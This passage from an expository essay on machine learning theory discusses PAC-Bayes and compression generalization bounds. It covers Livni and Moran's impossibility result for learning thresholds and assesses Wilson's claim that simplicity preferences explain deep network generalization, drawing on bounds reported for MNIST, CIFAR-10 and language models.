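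Negrea and colleagues treat linear regression with more inputs than examples in a similar way. The learned predictor fits every noisy label exactly, and Q is the predictor that the same method would produce if the labels had no noise. The resulting bound approaches the lowest achievable risk under conditions on the inputs that Bartlett and colleagues had identified. They first claimed the result under slightly weaker conditions and later corrected it, so it now essentially matches the earlier bound, with a different proof.

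This reply keeps uniform convergence useful for analysis, but it doesn't provide certificates. The bounds hold on average over training sets, and constructing Q requires facts that a practitioner lacks, such as the noise-free labels. The argument can also be circular. If Q is independent of the sample, its generalization gap is zero on average and the equation merely restates the original problem. Bazinet and colleagues' method has a similar structure and avoids these difficulties by measuring the difference on real data.

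### A simple task that PAC-Bayes cannot certify

Livni and Moran proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that PAC-Bayes analysis fails completely on some easy learning problems. Their example is learning a threshold on the whole numbers, where every number up to some k has one label and every larger number has the other. Any rule that picks a threshold consistent with the data needs fewer than 50 examples to reach an error below 25% with 99% confidence.

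For any learning algorithm, sample size and chosen level of KL divergence, there is a distribution of examples that makes the PAC-Bayes bound fail. With probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds that level or the risk exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior chosen without seeing the sample, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

In the theorem, the algorithm is fixed first, and the distribution of inputs is then chosen to defeat it. If the distribution is instead known before the algorithm is designed, the task is easy to certify. One can write down about 100 thresholds that split the inputs into small, roughly equally likely groups, give each threshold the same prior probability, and let the algorithm choose only among them. The KL divergence is then at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

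The proof uses Ramsey theory, which guarantees regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure. It finds a large set of numbers on which the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order of the examples rather than their values. A successful learner has to switch its answer near some training example, and the switch moves when that example moves. With enough possible positions, no single prior can give all of them a reasonable probability.

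This is a limit in principle, with little bearing on real networks. For numbers up to n, the sample size must grow with log* n, which is how many times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, log* n is only 5 for the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Learning the prior from half the examples also avoids the problem, because the other half can test the chosen threshold.

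### Does a bound explain generalization?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that existing theory accounts for how deep networks generalize. In his view, a good learner can represent almost any function but has a soft preference for simple ones. He illustrates this with a high-order polynomial whose penalty increases with the power of each term. It fits a straight line when the data are linear, yet a 150th-order version can also fit pure noise perfectly. On three regression problems, a 15th-order polynomial of this kind matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial at every sample size.

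PAC-Bayes and compression bounds both penalize the solution found rather than the number of possible solutions. Wilson stresses that they apply to networks with fixed weights. The simple recipe Wilson gives is to train a network by any method, measure its training loss and the size of its stored file, and put both into the compression bound.

Critics have two main objections. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the informative bounds apply to modified networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues' theorem about priors suggests that a low certificate only confirms a preference already in the prior. How strong each objection is depends on the case.

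Wilson's recipe is valid for Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit MNIST network after SGD, but the bound is vacuous. Even with no training errors, the network's file would have to shrink below about 5 KB for the bound to beat random guessing. The objection that only a modified version has an informative bound is correct for this network.

The best bound on CIFAR-10, 16.6% by Lotfi and colleagues, is effectively a test-set bound. Wilson cites it as evidence that these guarantees can be surprisingly tight, but it does not show that simplicity explains the network's success. Their 58.2% bound, which uses no learned starting point, does rest on a short description, but it covers a much less accurate network.

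Wilson's case is stronger for quantized language models. Quantizing the published GPT-2 small was enough to get an informative guarantee, and quantization can leave a model's answers nearly unchanged. However, the guarantee covers only contexts from the training data. Wilson also writes that recent bounds get tighter as models grow, but the bounds on the LLaMA2 models got looser as the models grew.

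Wilson also sees the ability to distinguish true labels from random ones as a strength of PAC-Bayes and compression bounds. A bound needs this ability to explain generalization, but the ability is not sufficient, since a test-set bound can have it too.

In the linear example, the ordinary classifier stores the noise from every training example, so it isn't simple in the sense that a PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed prior requires. It generalizes because the stored noise rarely affects its predictions on new inputs. A short description is therefore enough to guarantee good performance but isn't necessary for it. Wilson's account applies to the signal part of the classifier, but explaining why the stored noise does little harm requires something like Negrea and colleagues' argument.

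The objection that the guarantee comes mainly from the prior is weaker against Wilson when the prior comes from the architecture rather than the training data, because he proposes such a built-in preference as the explanation for generalization. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) likewise interprets PAC-Bayes bounds as capturing how well a learner's built-in preferences match the data. Wilson also cites evidence for these preferences that doesn't depend on bounds, from experiments in which researchers drew random weights until they found a network with low training loss. The networks found this way generalized about as well as networks trained by SGD. If most networks that fit the data also generalize, the training algorithm need not supply the preference.

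Why that preference exists and why it suits real data remain unexplained. Wilson argues that large networks favour functions with short descriptions and that real data tend to have short descriptions too. He says it is an open question why larger networks seem to favour such functions more strongly.
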